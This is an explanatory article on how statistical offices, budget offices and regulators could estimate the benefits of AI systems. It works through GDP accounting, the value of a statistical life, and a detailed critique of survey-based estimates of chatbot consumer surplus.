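# How public agencies could measure the benefits of AI systems

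## What a public estimate of AI's benefits would measure, and who would make it

A public estimate of the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's figure, usually in money, for what people gain from AI systems. Economists have made such estimates for cleaner air and safer roads for decades, so that officials could compare a policy's benefits with its cost. The benefits of AI are harder to estimate because many people use it for free, which leaves no price to base an estimate on, and because much of what they gain is time.

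In the United States, three kinds of agency would contribute. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a statistical office, compiles gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services produced in the country. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how bills before Congress would change federal spending and revenue. Regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compare the expected benefits and harms of their rules, using a method set by the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which also reviews the results.

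### One letter, four accounts

Suppose a tenant spends an hour with a free chatbot and writes a good letter asking a landlord to return a deposit. Without the chatbot, the tenant would have paid a freelance writer $80 for two hours' work on an equally good letter. The tenant's willingness to pay (WTP) for the letter, the most they would pay rather than go without it, is $120.

Those prices are invented, but the figure for the tenant's hour comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which values an hour of unpaid time at $20.27. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) subtracts about 17% in tax from the median hourly wage of $24.43, on the reasoning that an hour spent on a chore is an hour of leisure lost.

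| Who is counting | What they want to know | Effect of using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical office | What did the economy produce? | $80 less spending on letter-writing, and no entry for the chatbot |
| The tenant | How much better off am I? | A gain of $59.73 |
| Budget office | What happens to federal spending and revenue? | Up to $20 less tax |
| Regulator | Do the gains to everyone exceed the losses? | A net gain of $59.63, or $20.17 if the writer finds no other work |

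The writer's fee would have gone into GDP as household spending on a service, but the chatbot session leaves no such entry. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026) explain in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, a BEA working paper, that free AI services involve no recorded transaction. If advertising pays for the chatbot, statisticians can see only the sale of the advertising slot. If the tenant spends the $80 on shoes instead, total GDP ends up roughly where it would have been, but BEA doesn't record the $59.73 either way. Similarly, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value*, GDP fell when WhatsApp replaced paid texts because the revenue disappeared, even though users gained.

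The tenant's own figure takes two steps. Hiring the writer would have left the tenant $40 ahead, since a letter worth $120 would have cost $80. That $40 is consumer surplus, what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. With the chatbot the tenant pays nothing but gives up an hour, and so comes out $99.73 ahead. The chatbot improved matters by the difference, $59.73. (Economists can also ask users directly; the blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) reports a survey in which the average user wanted $98 to give up generative AI for a month.)

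The Treasury loses the tax that the writer would have paid on the fee, which is $20 at an assumed federal rate of 25%, though it may collect about as much from the shoe shop. It collects nothing on the tenant's gain, because money that a person didn't have to spend is not income.

A regulator has to count gains and losses for everyone affected. A benefit is anything people gain that they would pay for, and a cost is anything they give up. The costs here are the tenant's hour, worth $20.27 at the HHS rate, and the chatbot company's computing, say 10 cents. The benefit is the writer's two hours, which are now free for something else. If another client pays $80 for them, the writer loses nothing, and the net benefit (total benefits minus total costs) is $80 − $20.27 − $0.10, or $59.63. If no other client hires the writer, the writer has two idle hours instead of $80. At the HHS rate those hours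 are worth $40.54, which leaves the writer $39.46 worse off and cuts the net benefit to $20.17. The net benefit could be lower still, since a person short of work may not value an idle hour at $20.

### What each agency can and cannot answer

Statistical offices measure production, and BEA's recent work on AI does the same. Its director, Vipin Arora (2026), wrote in June that the bureau had made significant progress in estimating how much AI production, including data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use, contributes to the economy. He promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year. The BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) describe the project as an effort to measure AI production within the standard national accounts. These statistics measure the size of the industry. A $1 billion data centre built from American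 labour and materials adds $1 billion to GDP in the year of its construction, whether or not anyone later benefits from using it.

Nakamura and colleagues go further and add free AI to GDP, treating it as barter in which the household gets the service in exchange for its attention or data. But they value the service at what it costs to provide, as national accountants normally do, and contrast this with attempts to value consumer surplus. Their method would add about 10 cents to GDP for the tenant's letter. If the landlord's company used a chatbot to write its reply, the method would add nothing directly, because a service that a firm uses up in production is an input, not a final product.

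Budget offices estimate a bill's effects on the government's budget, which is a narrower task than estimating its benefits. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year, and its *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains how it makes them. Analysts start from the baseline, a forecast of the budget and the economy under current law, and estimate how a bill would change federal spending or revenue over the next five or ten years. They allow for changes in behaviour, such as more people claiming a benefit. Conventional estimates hold the size of the economy fixed, while dynamic scoring allows it to change.

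A budget score measures a bill's effect on the deficit, which can differ greatly from its social value. If a bill barred chatbots from drafting letters like the tenant's, and a million tenants a year were in the same position, they would lose $59.73 million a year. The bill's effect on the deficit would be close to zero because, with the size of the economy held fixed, tax on letter-writing fees would roughly replace tax on shoes. A bill that spent $5 million on inspectors who prevented $50 million of damage from faulty AI products would score as a cost of $5 million, adjusted for any change in tax revenue. CBO makes no policy recommendations because, it says, policy choices involve value judgments that the agency should not make.

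Besides effects on the federal budget, CBO's estimates include the costs that a bill's mandates would impose on companies and on state, local and tribal governments. CBO's description of a cost estimate does not list private benefits. The estimate for an AI safety bill could therefore include what developers would pay to comply but leave out the accidents the bill would prevent and the useful products it would delay.

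That wider question belongs to regulators, whom an executive order requires to weigh the costs and benefits of their largest rules. According to *Mortality Risk Valuation*, EPA's public explanation of its methods, the test is whether total benefits exceed total costs, because the people who gain could then in principle compensate the people who lose and still be better off. If the writer finds no other client, the tenant could pay $39.46 in compensation and keep $20.27. The tenant doesn't have to pay, however, and EPA acknowledges that this test leaves out how benefits and costs fall on different people, so officials need other information as well.

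Regulators also have to look for externalities, which are gains or losses that fall on people outside a transaction. Suppose one chatbot letter in a thousand cites a law that does not exist, and the landlord who receives it spends $500 on a lawyer to find that out. The expected loss is 50 cents a letter. Neither the tenant nor the chatbot company bears this loss, so neither notices that the net benefit falls from $59.63 to $59.13. Economists do not normally treat the writer's lost $80 fee as an externality, because the tenant keeps that money. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists some uncounted costs of AI that may be far larger than a lawyer's bill, including cyberattacks, loss of privacy and the erosion of intellectual property, and proposes that an official account of AI subtract them.

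### The gain over the next best tool

Each of these sums depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the product or the rule. The figure of $59.73 is right only if the tenant would otherwise have hired the writer, and many people would not have. Someone who valued the letter at only $50 would have gone without it rather than pay $80, so their gain from using the chatbot is $50 − $20.27, or $29.73. An analyst who valued every chatbot letter at the professional's rate would overstate the total, and the error would grow as people used chatbots for more things they would never have paid anyone to do.

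Rival products matter even more. Suppose a second free chatbot would have produced the same letter in 70 minutes. Without the first chatbot, the tenant would lose ten minutes, worth $3.38. Losing only the second would cost the tenant nothing. Losing both would send the tenant back to the writer, at a cost of $59.73. So the benefit of one AI product is its gain over the next best tool, and the benefits of single products do not add up to the benefit of having chatbots at all. The relevant kind of number is $3.38 for a rule that delays one company's model by a few months, and $59.73 for a rule that closes every chatbot.

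Researchers can study what people would have done without AI. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They estimated how much of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, a chatbot could have helped with. They used that measure to isolate the part of later ChatGPT adoption that did not reflect a change in the household's life, such as someone losing a job. Adoption did not change the total time households spent on productive online tasks, but it increased their time on leisure sites. Browsing time fell mostly in categories such as search and news.

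For much home use, then, the next best tool was probably a free search engine rather than a paid professional, so the benefit is mostly saved time. Blank and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. At 100%, a two-hour task takes one hour, and the saved hour is worth $20.27 at the HHS rate. The researchers could observe how much time people spent but not what they got done, so the efficiency figure depends on a model of how households divide their day. Their data also omit phones. They estimate that adoption raised leisure browsing by about 150 log points, to roughly four and a half times its former level, which is hard to believe of a typical household. These problems make the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

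### Valuing a smaller risk of death

Some AI systems, such as those that read medical scans or drive cars, may prevent or cause deaths. To put these effects on the same scale as saved hours, US agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death that together prevent one expected death. EPA gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay $100 each, on average, to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. The group can expect one fewer death and would together pay $10 million. The VSL is therefore $10 million, though this is not the price of any particular person's life.

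HHS values a statistical life at $14.1 million for 2026, or $141 a person for a 1-in-100,000 cut in the risk of death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. Much of the evidence for such figures comes from wages. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,410 more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it accept that risk at a rate of $14.1 million per expected death. Other studies ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. EPA's older default, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, comes from 26 studies, 21 based on wages and five on surveys.

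Kearsley explains how HHS estimates the value of a statistical life (VSL). A review of the research gave values from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, with a midpoint of $9.0 million. Inflation and growth in real earnings since then add about 55%, which raises the midpoint to $14.0 million in 2025. Another year of earnings growth, at 1.117%, raises it to $14.1 million, assuming the VSL rises in proportion to income. The Department of Transportation started from $9.1 million in 2012 and made similar adjustments. The two agencies' figures are close largely because they started from nearly the same value, so their agreement is weak evidence that the true figure is $14 million. HHS's range for 2026 is $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

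Suppose an AI system that reads scans cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for two million patients. It would prevent an expected 20 deaths a year. At $14.1 million each, that is a benefit of $282 million, with a range of $132 million to $430 million using the HHS low and high values. A system that raised the risk by the same amount would count as a cost of the same size. Valuing years of life instead of deaths prevented can change the estimate more than moving within that range. HHS values a year of life at $611,000, which it gets by dividing $14.1 million by 23.1, the years a 40-year-old has left with later years discounted at 3%. If the 20 patients were already very ill and the system gave each of them six more months, the benefit on this measure would be about $6 million.

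An agency can have a VSL and decline to use it. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes how EPA, in a January 2026 rule on emissions from gas turbines, said it would stop putting money values on avoided health harms while it looked for other techniques. EPA's reason was that the dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. A month later the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its own 2024 guidance on the VSL and went back to its earlier method, partly because the guidance appeared to inflate benefits to justify rules. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, disputes EPA's reasoning point by point and argues that the agency has abandoned its own guidelines and decades of expert advice. The critics have the stronger argument about uncertainty, because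 omitting a dollar figure gives no more certainty than reporting a wide range, and a reader who adds up the benefits will treat the missing figure as zero.

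## What free AI tools are worth to the people who use them

The tenant's letter used invented prices, but a government that wants a real total has to find out what users would pay for a tool, or accept to give it up. When a product has a price, economists can study purchases. An estimate cited in *How much is social media worth?* puts eBay users' median consumer surplus at $4 per transaction in 2003. Free chatbots leave no purchases to study, so economists run choice experiments, in which they offer people money to go without a product and record who accepts. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) applied this method to digital goods, and *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to chatbots.

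### One question, seven offers

Each person in the chatbot survey answered one yes-or-no question about whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, for a month in return for a stated sum. Software drew the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. A person's willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which they would give up something they already have, so someone who turns down $50 has a WTA of more than $50.

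One answer reveals little about one person. But chance decides who sees which offer, so the share of people who refuse $50 when they see it is a fair estimate of the share of all users who would refuse $50. Seven offers give seven points, and the researchers draw a smooth curve through them with a logit model, a standard formula for yes-or-no choices:

Share accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

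The data determine α and β. The slope, β, measures how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the price, each doubling of the offer multiplies the odds of acceptance (the number of people who accept for each one who refuses) by the same factor, 2^β.

Half of users accept when the exponent is zero, which gives the median:

Median WTA = e^(−α/β)

The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, from an offer of zero up to the highest offer of $500:

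Mean WTA = ∫ from 0 to 500 of (1 − share accepting p) dp

If three users would accept no less than $1, $5 and $300 respectively, all three refuse any offer below $1, two refuse offers between $1 and $5, and one refuses offers between $5 and $300. The area under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer is (1 × $1) + (2/3 × $4) + (1/3 × $295) = $102, which is also the mean of the three amounts. The median is $5.

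A paying subscriber who gives up the tool also saves the subscription fee. Someone who values a chatbot at $70 a month and pays $20 for it would therefore want at least $50 a month to stop using it. Willingness to accept (WTA) therefore already measures consumer surplus, with no need to subtract the price.

### From one month to a national total

Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited both samples through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them to the US adult population by age, gender and ethnicity.

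| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents after data cleaning | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The 2026 total of $172.3 billion is the mean value of $124.50 a month, or $1,494 a year, multiplied by 115.33 million users. Using the median of $11.48 a month, or $137.76 a year, gives $15.9 billion, so the total based on the mean is almost eleven times as large.

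The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in its results table and about $3.40 in its abstract, but as $2.27 in two places in the text. Depending on which figure is correct, the median rose either a little more than threefold or fivefold in under a year. It was small in both surveys, and smaller still (52 cents) among 502 people the team surveyed in December 2024.

*What is generative AI worth?*, a page where Nguyen tracks the estimate over time, adds a third survey, from July 2026. The total had reached $183 billion, 58% above July 2025, but individual valuations had fallen slightly since March. The number of users must therefore have risen to at least 122 million, because it would take that many people at $124.50 a month to produce $183 billion. Nguyen splits each change in the total into a part due to valuations, a part due to new users and a remainder due to both changing together. For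 the $56 billion rise between July 2025 and March 2026, the table above gives about $31 billion, $19 billion and $5 billion respectively.

It is harder to judge how much of that earlier rise reflects a real change in what people think of AI. *AI’s Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) had already put the total for 2024 at $97 billion. *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* (Collis) calculates this as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months. The $98 is the same as in the 2025 column, though Collis dates that survey to the end of 2024. The increase from $97 billion to $116 billion therefore comes entirely from counting more users.

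Collis also lists the share of users who preferred to keep AI at each of seven offers, which ran from $1 to $400:

| Offer | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share keeping AI | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

Joining these points with straight lines, starting from 100% at an offer of zero, gives an area under the curve of $98.06. So the $98 mean appears to come from a curve that stops at $400, while the $124.50 mean for 2026 comes from one that runs to $500. If the 2026 curve also stopped at $400, its mean would be about $106, and the rise would be about 8% instead of 27%.

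The user counts have a similar problem. For July 2025 the team used an adoption rate of 48%, which the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming had measured that February. The same economists measured 55% in August 2025. Using the August rate raises the 2025 total to $133 billion and lowers the increase by March 2026 from 48% to 29%.

### Why the mean is the right average, and a fragile one

A cost-benefit analysis needs the sum of everyone's gains, which equals the mean gain times the number of people. In the example of three users, closing the service would make them lose $306 in total, or 3 × $102. Three times the median is $15, which roughly covers only the losses of the two people who hardly care about the service. The median is useful for describing a typical user, but an agency that multiplied it by the number of users would leave out most of the value.

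The mean, however, depends on a few people with very high valuations. With a median of m dollars, the fitted curve can be rewritten as the share of users who refuse an offer:

Share refusing p = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^β)

The published results do not include the slope β, but the reported mean of $124.50 implies that it is about 0.41. With m at $11.48, the area up to $500 is about $127 if β is 0.40 and about $125 if it is 0.41.

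A table in the appendix provides a check on the slope. It lists average marginal effects, which measure how much the probability of accepting rises when the logarithm of the price rises by one. In the regression that controls only for demographics, the effect is 0.087, or 8.7 percentage points. In a logit model, this effect equals β times the average of P(1 − P), where P is the probability of accepting. On the curve above, P runs from 27% at $1 to 82% at $500, and P(1 − P) averages 0.208 over the seven offers. Dividing 0.087 by 0.208 gives a slope of 0.42.

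With a slope β of 0.41, the fitted curve has no finite mean unless someone chooses a highest offer. At high offers the share refusing is close to (m/p)^β, so the area under the curve up to a cap of C dollars grows roughly in proportion to C^(1−β), or C^0.59. The area would approach a limit as the cap rises only if β were above 1.

Raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 adds $77 to the mean and takes it to about $202, which can be worked out by hand. At $500, p/m is 43.6, and 43.6 to the power 0.41 is 4.70, so the share refusing is 1/5.70, or 17.5%. The same steps give 15.3% at $750 and 13.8% at $1,000. The share averages about 15.4% over this range, and 15.4% of the extra $500 is $77. Repeating the calculation for other caps gives the following.

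| Highest offer counted | Mean WTA per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $90 billion |
| $500 | $125 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $280 billion |
| $2,000 | $322 | $446 billion |

Almost half of the published mean comes from the range between $200 and $500, and the survey tested no offers between those two amounts. About 270 people saw each offer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% refused $500 and conclude that their total may be too low, because the cap excludes anything those people would have wanted above that amount. But the curve predicts that 17.5% would refuse. If the true share is 12%, the curve is too high near $500, and correcting it would lower the mean by roughly $8. The cap probably lowers the estimate by more than the shape of the curve raises it.

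Surveying more people would not solve this problem, because the total depends on how people would respond to offers that the survey did not include. A statistical office could offer $1,000 and $2,000 to a larger group of heavy users. It could also publish the total at several caps, so that readers can see that the $172 billion figure is based on a cap of $500.

Other features of the sample matter less and could bias the estimate in either direction. The count of users leaves out everyone over 64, which lowers the total. But people who take paid surveys online may be keener on AI than the average user, which could raise the estimate considerably, since the median valuation of regular users was $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent ones. One respondent in four had a paid subscription, in some cases from an employer, while New England Public Media (2026), citing the Bank of America Institute,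 reported that about 3% of US households were paying for AI in February. One figure covers users and the other all households, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the survey drew unusually committed users.

### What people would accept and what they would pay

The survey is compatible with the low number of paying households because the two reflect different choices. On the fitted curve, 44% of users would refuse $20 to go without AI for a month, and by refusing they would keep every AI tool, including the free ones. Few people spend $20 on AI, but those who decline a subscription still have the free version, so their decision shows only that the paid version is not worth $20 more to them. To learn what people would pay to have AI at all, an economist would have to take the free versions away first.

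Even then the two measures would differ. WTP, used earlier to value the tenant's letter, cannot exceed what the person can afford, while WTA has no such limit. Surveys also commonly find that people ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, partly because they dislike losing what they already have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose WTA because their respondents already had the tools, and for the same reason it suits a rule that would take existing chatbots away. WTP is the better measure for a rule that delays a model nobody has used yet, and it would usually give a smaller number.

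Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, measured willingness to pay with real money. They asked American parents of teenagers to bid for a three-month premium plan for a leading AI model, worth $60, for their child's use. A computer drew a random sum. Parents who had bid more than that sum got the plan, and the others got the sum in cash. Economists call this a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery. Parents do best by bidding what the plan is worth to them, because the bid decides only whether they get the plan, while chance sets how much money they give up for it. For example, if the plan is worth $25 to a parent who bids $40, and the draw is $30, the parent gets a $25 plan instead of $30 in cash.

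Each parent bid four times, assuming in turn that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The average bid rose by $1.83 for every ten points, or about $11 from the lowest share to the highest, an increase of more than 60%. The starting bid was therefore at most about $18, so even with 80% of teenagers using AI, the average parent would pay less than half the retail price. Most of the families already had the free version. Adding the bids together could overstate the total benefit, because part of each bid is for keeping up with other families, and those gains partly cancel out when everyone buys.

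People's bids also depend on how well they understand the tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people bid for the chance to have an AI tool draw a diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. They had first watched the tool fail on one, three or five of ten diagrams. If the same error rates had held for their own diagrams, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. People who saw more errors bid less, but bids fell by only six cents while the expected reward fell by 20, though some participants may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions. If users misjudge a tool in this way, their willingness to pay measures what they expect from it, which can change with experience.

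The Star's *Earn less but get help from AI* (2024) reported an experiment in which writers were willing to take lower pay in exchange for AI help, much as workers accept lower wages for safer jobs.

### Answers that cost nothing

The Stanford survey was hypothetical, and nobody in it gave up a chatbot or received $500. Economists call the gap between what people say and what they do hypothetical bias, and its direction is not obvious. *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment* lists earlier food experiments, including one that found no gap for five kinds of beef and others that found a gap for organic tomatoes and for ham sandwiches. Shoppers who only imagine paying tend to overstate what they would pay. People who are asked how much money they would accept to give something up may instead understate it. Collis reports that people who actually had to leave Facebook wanted 3.5 times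 as much as people who answered a hypothetical question about it.

The reason may be that a hypothetical choice has no consequences. Someone who would never leave Facebook for $20 can accept a hypothetical $20 offer without thinking about the month ahead. If the same ratio held for chatbots, the mean would be about $436 a month and the total about $600 billion a year. No one has shown that it does, and a ratio from a social network is a poor guide to a writing and search tool, because leaving a social network cuts a person off from friends.

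An experiment has real stakes if some participants actually receive the money and have to stop using the product. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 19,923 American users of four social networks. It estimates average monthly values of $101 for Facebook, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. The researchers told respondents that they would carry out the choices of some people picked at random, which was one in a hundred in the second round. They checked people's accounts before paying. They also varied the highest price on the list between $100, $150 and $200, because a list that runs to $200 can suggest that a high price is reasonable. The chatbot survey used only one maximum price, and a repeat could randomise it in the same way.

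The nearest thing to such a test for AI tools is a study of loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people $40 a week to stop using AI assistants. They screened 7,900 ChatGPT users in the United States and enrolled 625 who used it for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for that payment. They randomly assigned participants to abstain for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages sent from any device.

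The trial does not give an average valuation, because it offered only $40 a week and left out everyone who refused. It does put an upper limit on what some regular users would need to be paid to give up AI, since all the participants accepted that rate, about $173 a month, before the trial began. But of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished the final survey, 49 had used an AI assistant, although abstaining would have earned them $80. Some may have hoped to go unnoticed. Others may have found, once they were without AI, that it was worth more to them than they had thought. If that is common, surveys that ask people to imagine a month without AI will produce valuations that are too low.

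Two weeks after the trial ended, the long abstainers reported using AI less than the other group did, although ChatGPT's usage records showed no statistically significant difference. Part of the money people demand for giving up a tool may be compensation for breaking a habit, and that part would shrink after a few weeks without the tool. The abstainers also became slightly less lonely, a side effect that users may not foresee when they name a price.

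### All tools, one tool and a longer absence

The Stanford question covers every AI chatbot at once, so the $172 billion is an estimate of what users would lose if all of them closed, not of what any one product is worth. The average respondent used 2.6 AI products, and people who used several did not have significantly higher valuations, which the researchers take as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes. Responses to a hypothetical price rise also suggest this. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. A user who lost only ChatGPT could switch to another chatbot, so the loss would be much less than $124.50 a month.

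To value a single improvement, a regulator would need a different experiment, in which the products on offer differ in one feature at a time. Benedetti and Blasco (2026) registered a study of this kind in May, *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?* Students will choose between subscriptions that vary in price, accuracy, privacy, usage limits and other features. If one plan is ten points more accurate than another and costs $3 more, and students choose the two about equally often, the extra accuracy is worth about $3 to them.

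The wording of the Stanford question leaves some doubt about what people thought they were giving up. The body of the paper describes the question as covering "all AI tools", but the reprinted questionnaire says "any AI tool like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot". A respondent could read that as giving up one tool of their choice, a much smaller sacrifice, which might explain some of the very low valuations. The authors acknowledge that respondents may also have forgotten the AI built into search results and customer service.

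Multiplying the value of one month by 12 assumes that a year without AI is exactly 12 times as bad as a month without it. According to the paper, people might want more than 12 times as much to give up AI for a year. A student can put off a project for a month but not for a year, and someone whose job has come to depend on AI could lose the job. People might also want less, because over a year they find other ways of working and the habit fades. A survey using this method could settle the question by offering some respondents a sum for one month and others a sum for a year.

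Another difficulty is that each person considers giving up the service alone, while a policy might affect everyone. This matters on social networks, where Aral and colleagues estimate that 8.1% to 23.7% of a network's value to its users comes from their connections to particular people there. A user whose friends had all left would therefore accept less money to leave too. Chatbot users do not talk to each other through the chatbot, but the parents' bids suggest that what one family gains from AI still depends on how many others have it.

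### GDP-B

A statistical office with reliable valuations would still need a rule for combining them with ordinary output. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues proposed one in *GDP-B* (2019; final version 2025). Their measure, GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), adds consumer surplus from new and free goods to GDP.

The starting point is a way of valuing a change in what people consume between two years. It multiplies the change in the quantity of each good by the average of its old and new prices:

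Change in welfare = sum over all goods of ½ (old price + new price) × (new quantity − old quantity)

A new good has no old price. The economists fill the gap with a reservation price, which is the price just high enough that nobody would buy the good. Since the old quantity was zero, a new good adds

½ (reservation price + new price) × new quantity

Suppose an AI service launches at $20 a month, its reservation price is $50, and people buy 10 million months of it in the first year. The formula gives ½ × $70 × 10 million, or $350 million, of which $200 million is spending on the service and $150 million is consumer surplus. If the service is free and people still use 10 million months of it, the formula gives ½ × $50 × 10 million, or $250 million, none of which appears as household spending.

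The estimated gain rises with the reservation price, so a reservation price known to be too low gives a lower bound on the gain. Brynjolfsson (2025) lists such a bound for real GDP growth among the framework's results. The factor of one half assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, which fits chatbots badly. Half of users would give up AI for $11, while some would refuse $500. A straight line down from $500 would put the average surplus at $250 a month, twice the mean from the choice experiment. For goods like this, measuring the whole demand curve is safer than guessing the price at which demand reaches zero.

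To fill in the formula, the economists ran choice experiments with real consequences on Facebook users in the United States. They found that counting Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to growth between 2004 and 2017. They also tested other free services, including WhatsApp, Instagram and digital maps, in a Dutch university laboratory, with participants who did not represent the whole population. For smartphone cameras they used a lottery like the one for parents, and estimated from it that better smartphones added about 0.63 points a year. This estimate is much larger than the one for Facebook, but it comes from a much narrower sample.

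US GDP is roughly $30 trillion a year, so the rise in surplus from AI, from $116 billion to $172 billion, is a little under 0.2% of GDP. Using the median instead of the mean, the surplus rises from about $4 billion to $16 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. The higher figure would be a large contribution for a single family of products in under a year, while the lower one would be too small to see in official growth rates after rounding.

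Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) answer several objections in *GDP-B*, a late draft of the published paper. One is that a free good must be worth nothing at the margin, because people use it until one more use adds no value. They reply that the last use may be worth nothing, but losing all the uses would still leave people worse off, just as a household would not pay for one more glass of tap water but would pay a great deal to keep the tap. Another objection is that users give their attention and data in exchange for the service. They reply that a person deciding how much money to accept for giving up Facebook takes those drawbacks into account, so the valuation is already net of them. That holds only for the drawbacks people notice.

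The most serious objection is that national accountants match everything households consume with something that somebody produced, and no company records producing $172 billion of chatbot benefits. Paul Schreyer, a former director of statistics at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has suggested, and the economists agree, that households produce the benefits themselves by combining the free tool with their own time and equipment, as they do when they cook a meal. Schreyer would put the estimates in a satellite account, an official supplement to the national accounts, where they would not affect GDP. This seems the right place for the AI estimates, because the total changes by more than $100 billion depending on the choice of the highest offer.

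### How much of the gain companies keep

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that, whatever the exact total, users gain far more from AI than AI companies earn. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the comparison for 2024, when users in the United States gained $97 billion and OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in roughly $7 billion from generative AI there. The users' share of the combined amount was 93%. Comparing the March 2026 estimate with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025 gives users a share of at least 92%.

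Both sets of figures are consistent with a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators kept only about 3% of what society gained from major new technologies between roughly 1950 and 2000. If AI follows the same pattern, a government that judged its value from company profits would count only about one dollar in 33 of the benefit.

The comparison with AI is only rough. Nordhaus estimated innovators' profits, while the AI figures use revenue. Companies still have to pay for chips, electricity and staff out of that revenue, and can end up with a loss. The AI figures also leave out sales to businesses, but almost half of the survey's respondents use AI for work, so part of the value they report may already be in GDP as their employers' output. Using the median instead of the mean lowers the users' gain to $15.9 billion, against $14.2 billion of revenue, and their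 share from 92% to 53%.

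## Harms that users' valuations leave out

When people name the price at which they would give up a product, they allow for the drawbacks they notice. That price can still be high for a harmful product, because users may misjudge its effect on them, its popularity may make life worse for people who go without it, and it may harm bystanders. Most of the evidence on misjudgement and on non-users comes from social media, which economists have studied with real payments for longer than they have studied chatbots.

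### A month without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median user wanted $100 to do so. Yet those who deactivated reported greater well-being than those who stayed. They also spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. After the four weeks, they used Facebook much less than before.

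Forecasting error could explain why people ask a high price to give up Facebook and then feel better without it. Someone who checks it twenty times a day may picture a month of wanting to check it, without foreseeing that the urge will fade. Economists call this projection bias, the assumption that future tastes will match today's. Habit could also explain the pattern, as it may for chatbots, and people mostly feel the discomfort of breaking a habit only once.

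Suppose a user wants $30 to give up a chatbot for a month, with $18 for breaking the habit and $12 for the lost usefulness. The user breaks the habit only once, so a year without the chatbot would cost that person $18 + (12 × $12), or $162. Multiplying the monthly figure by 12 gives $360 because it counts the $18 every month.

The Facebook experiment suggests how large the misjudgement might be. The payment people wanted for deactivating their accounts fell by 14% after four weeks away, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* An earlier version of the Facebook paper called such biases minor compared with the surplus, while the published abstract stresses that the usual measures may overstate it. For chatbots, a 14% cut would lower the March 2026 estimate from $172 billion to $148 billion. The choice of the highest offer can change the estimate by more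 than that. The paid break from AI assistants described earlier cannot provide a better percentage.

### Paying for everyone to leave

Standard consumer surplus compares using a product with going without it while everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this is the wrong comparison when going without a product becomes worse as more people use it. For example, a student without TikTok feels left out only because other students have it.

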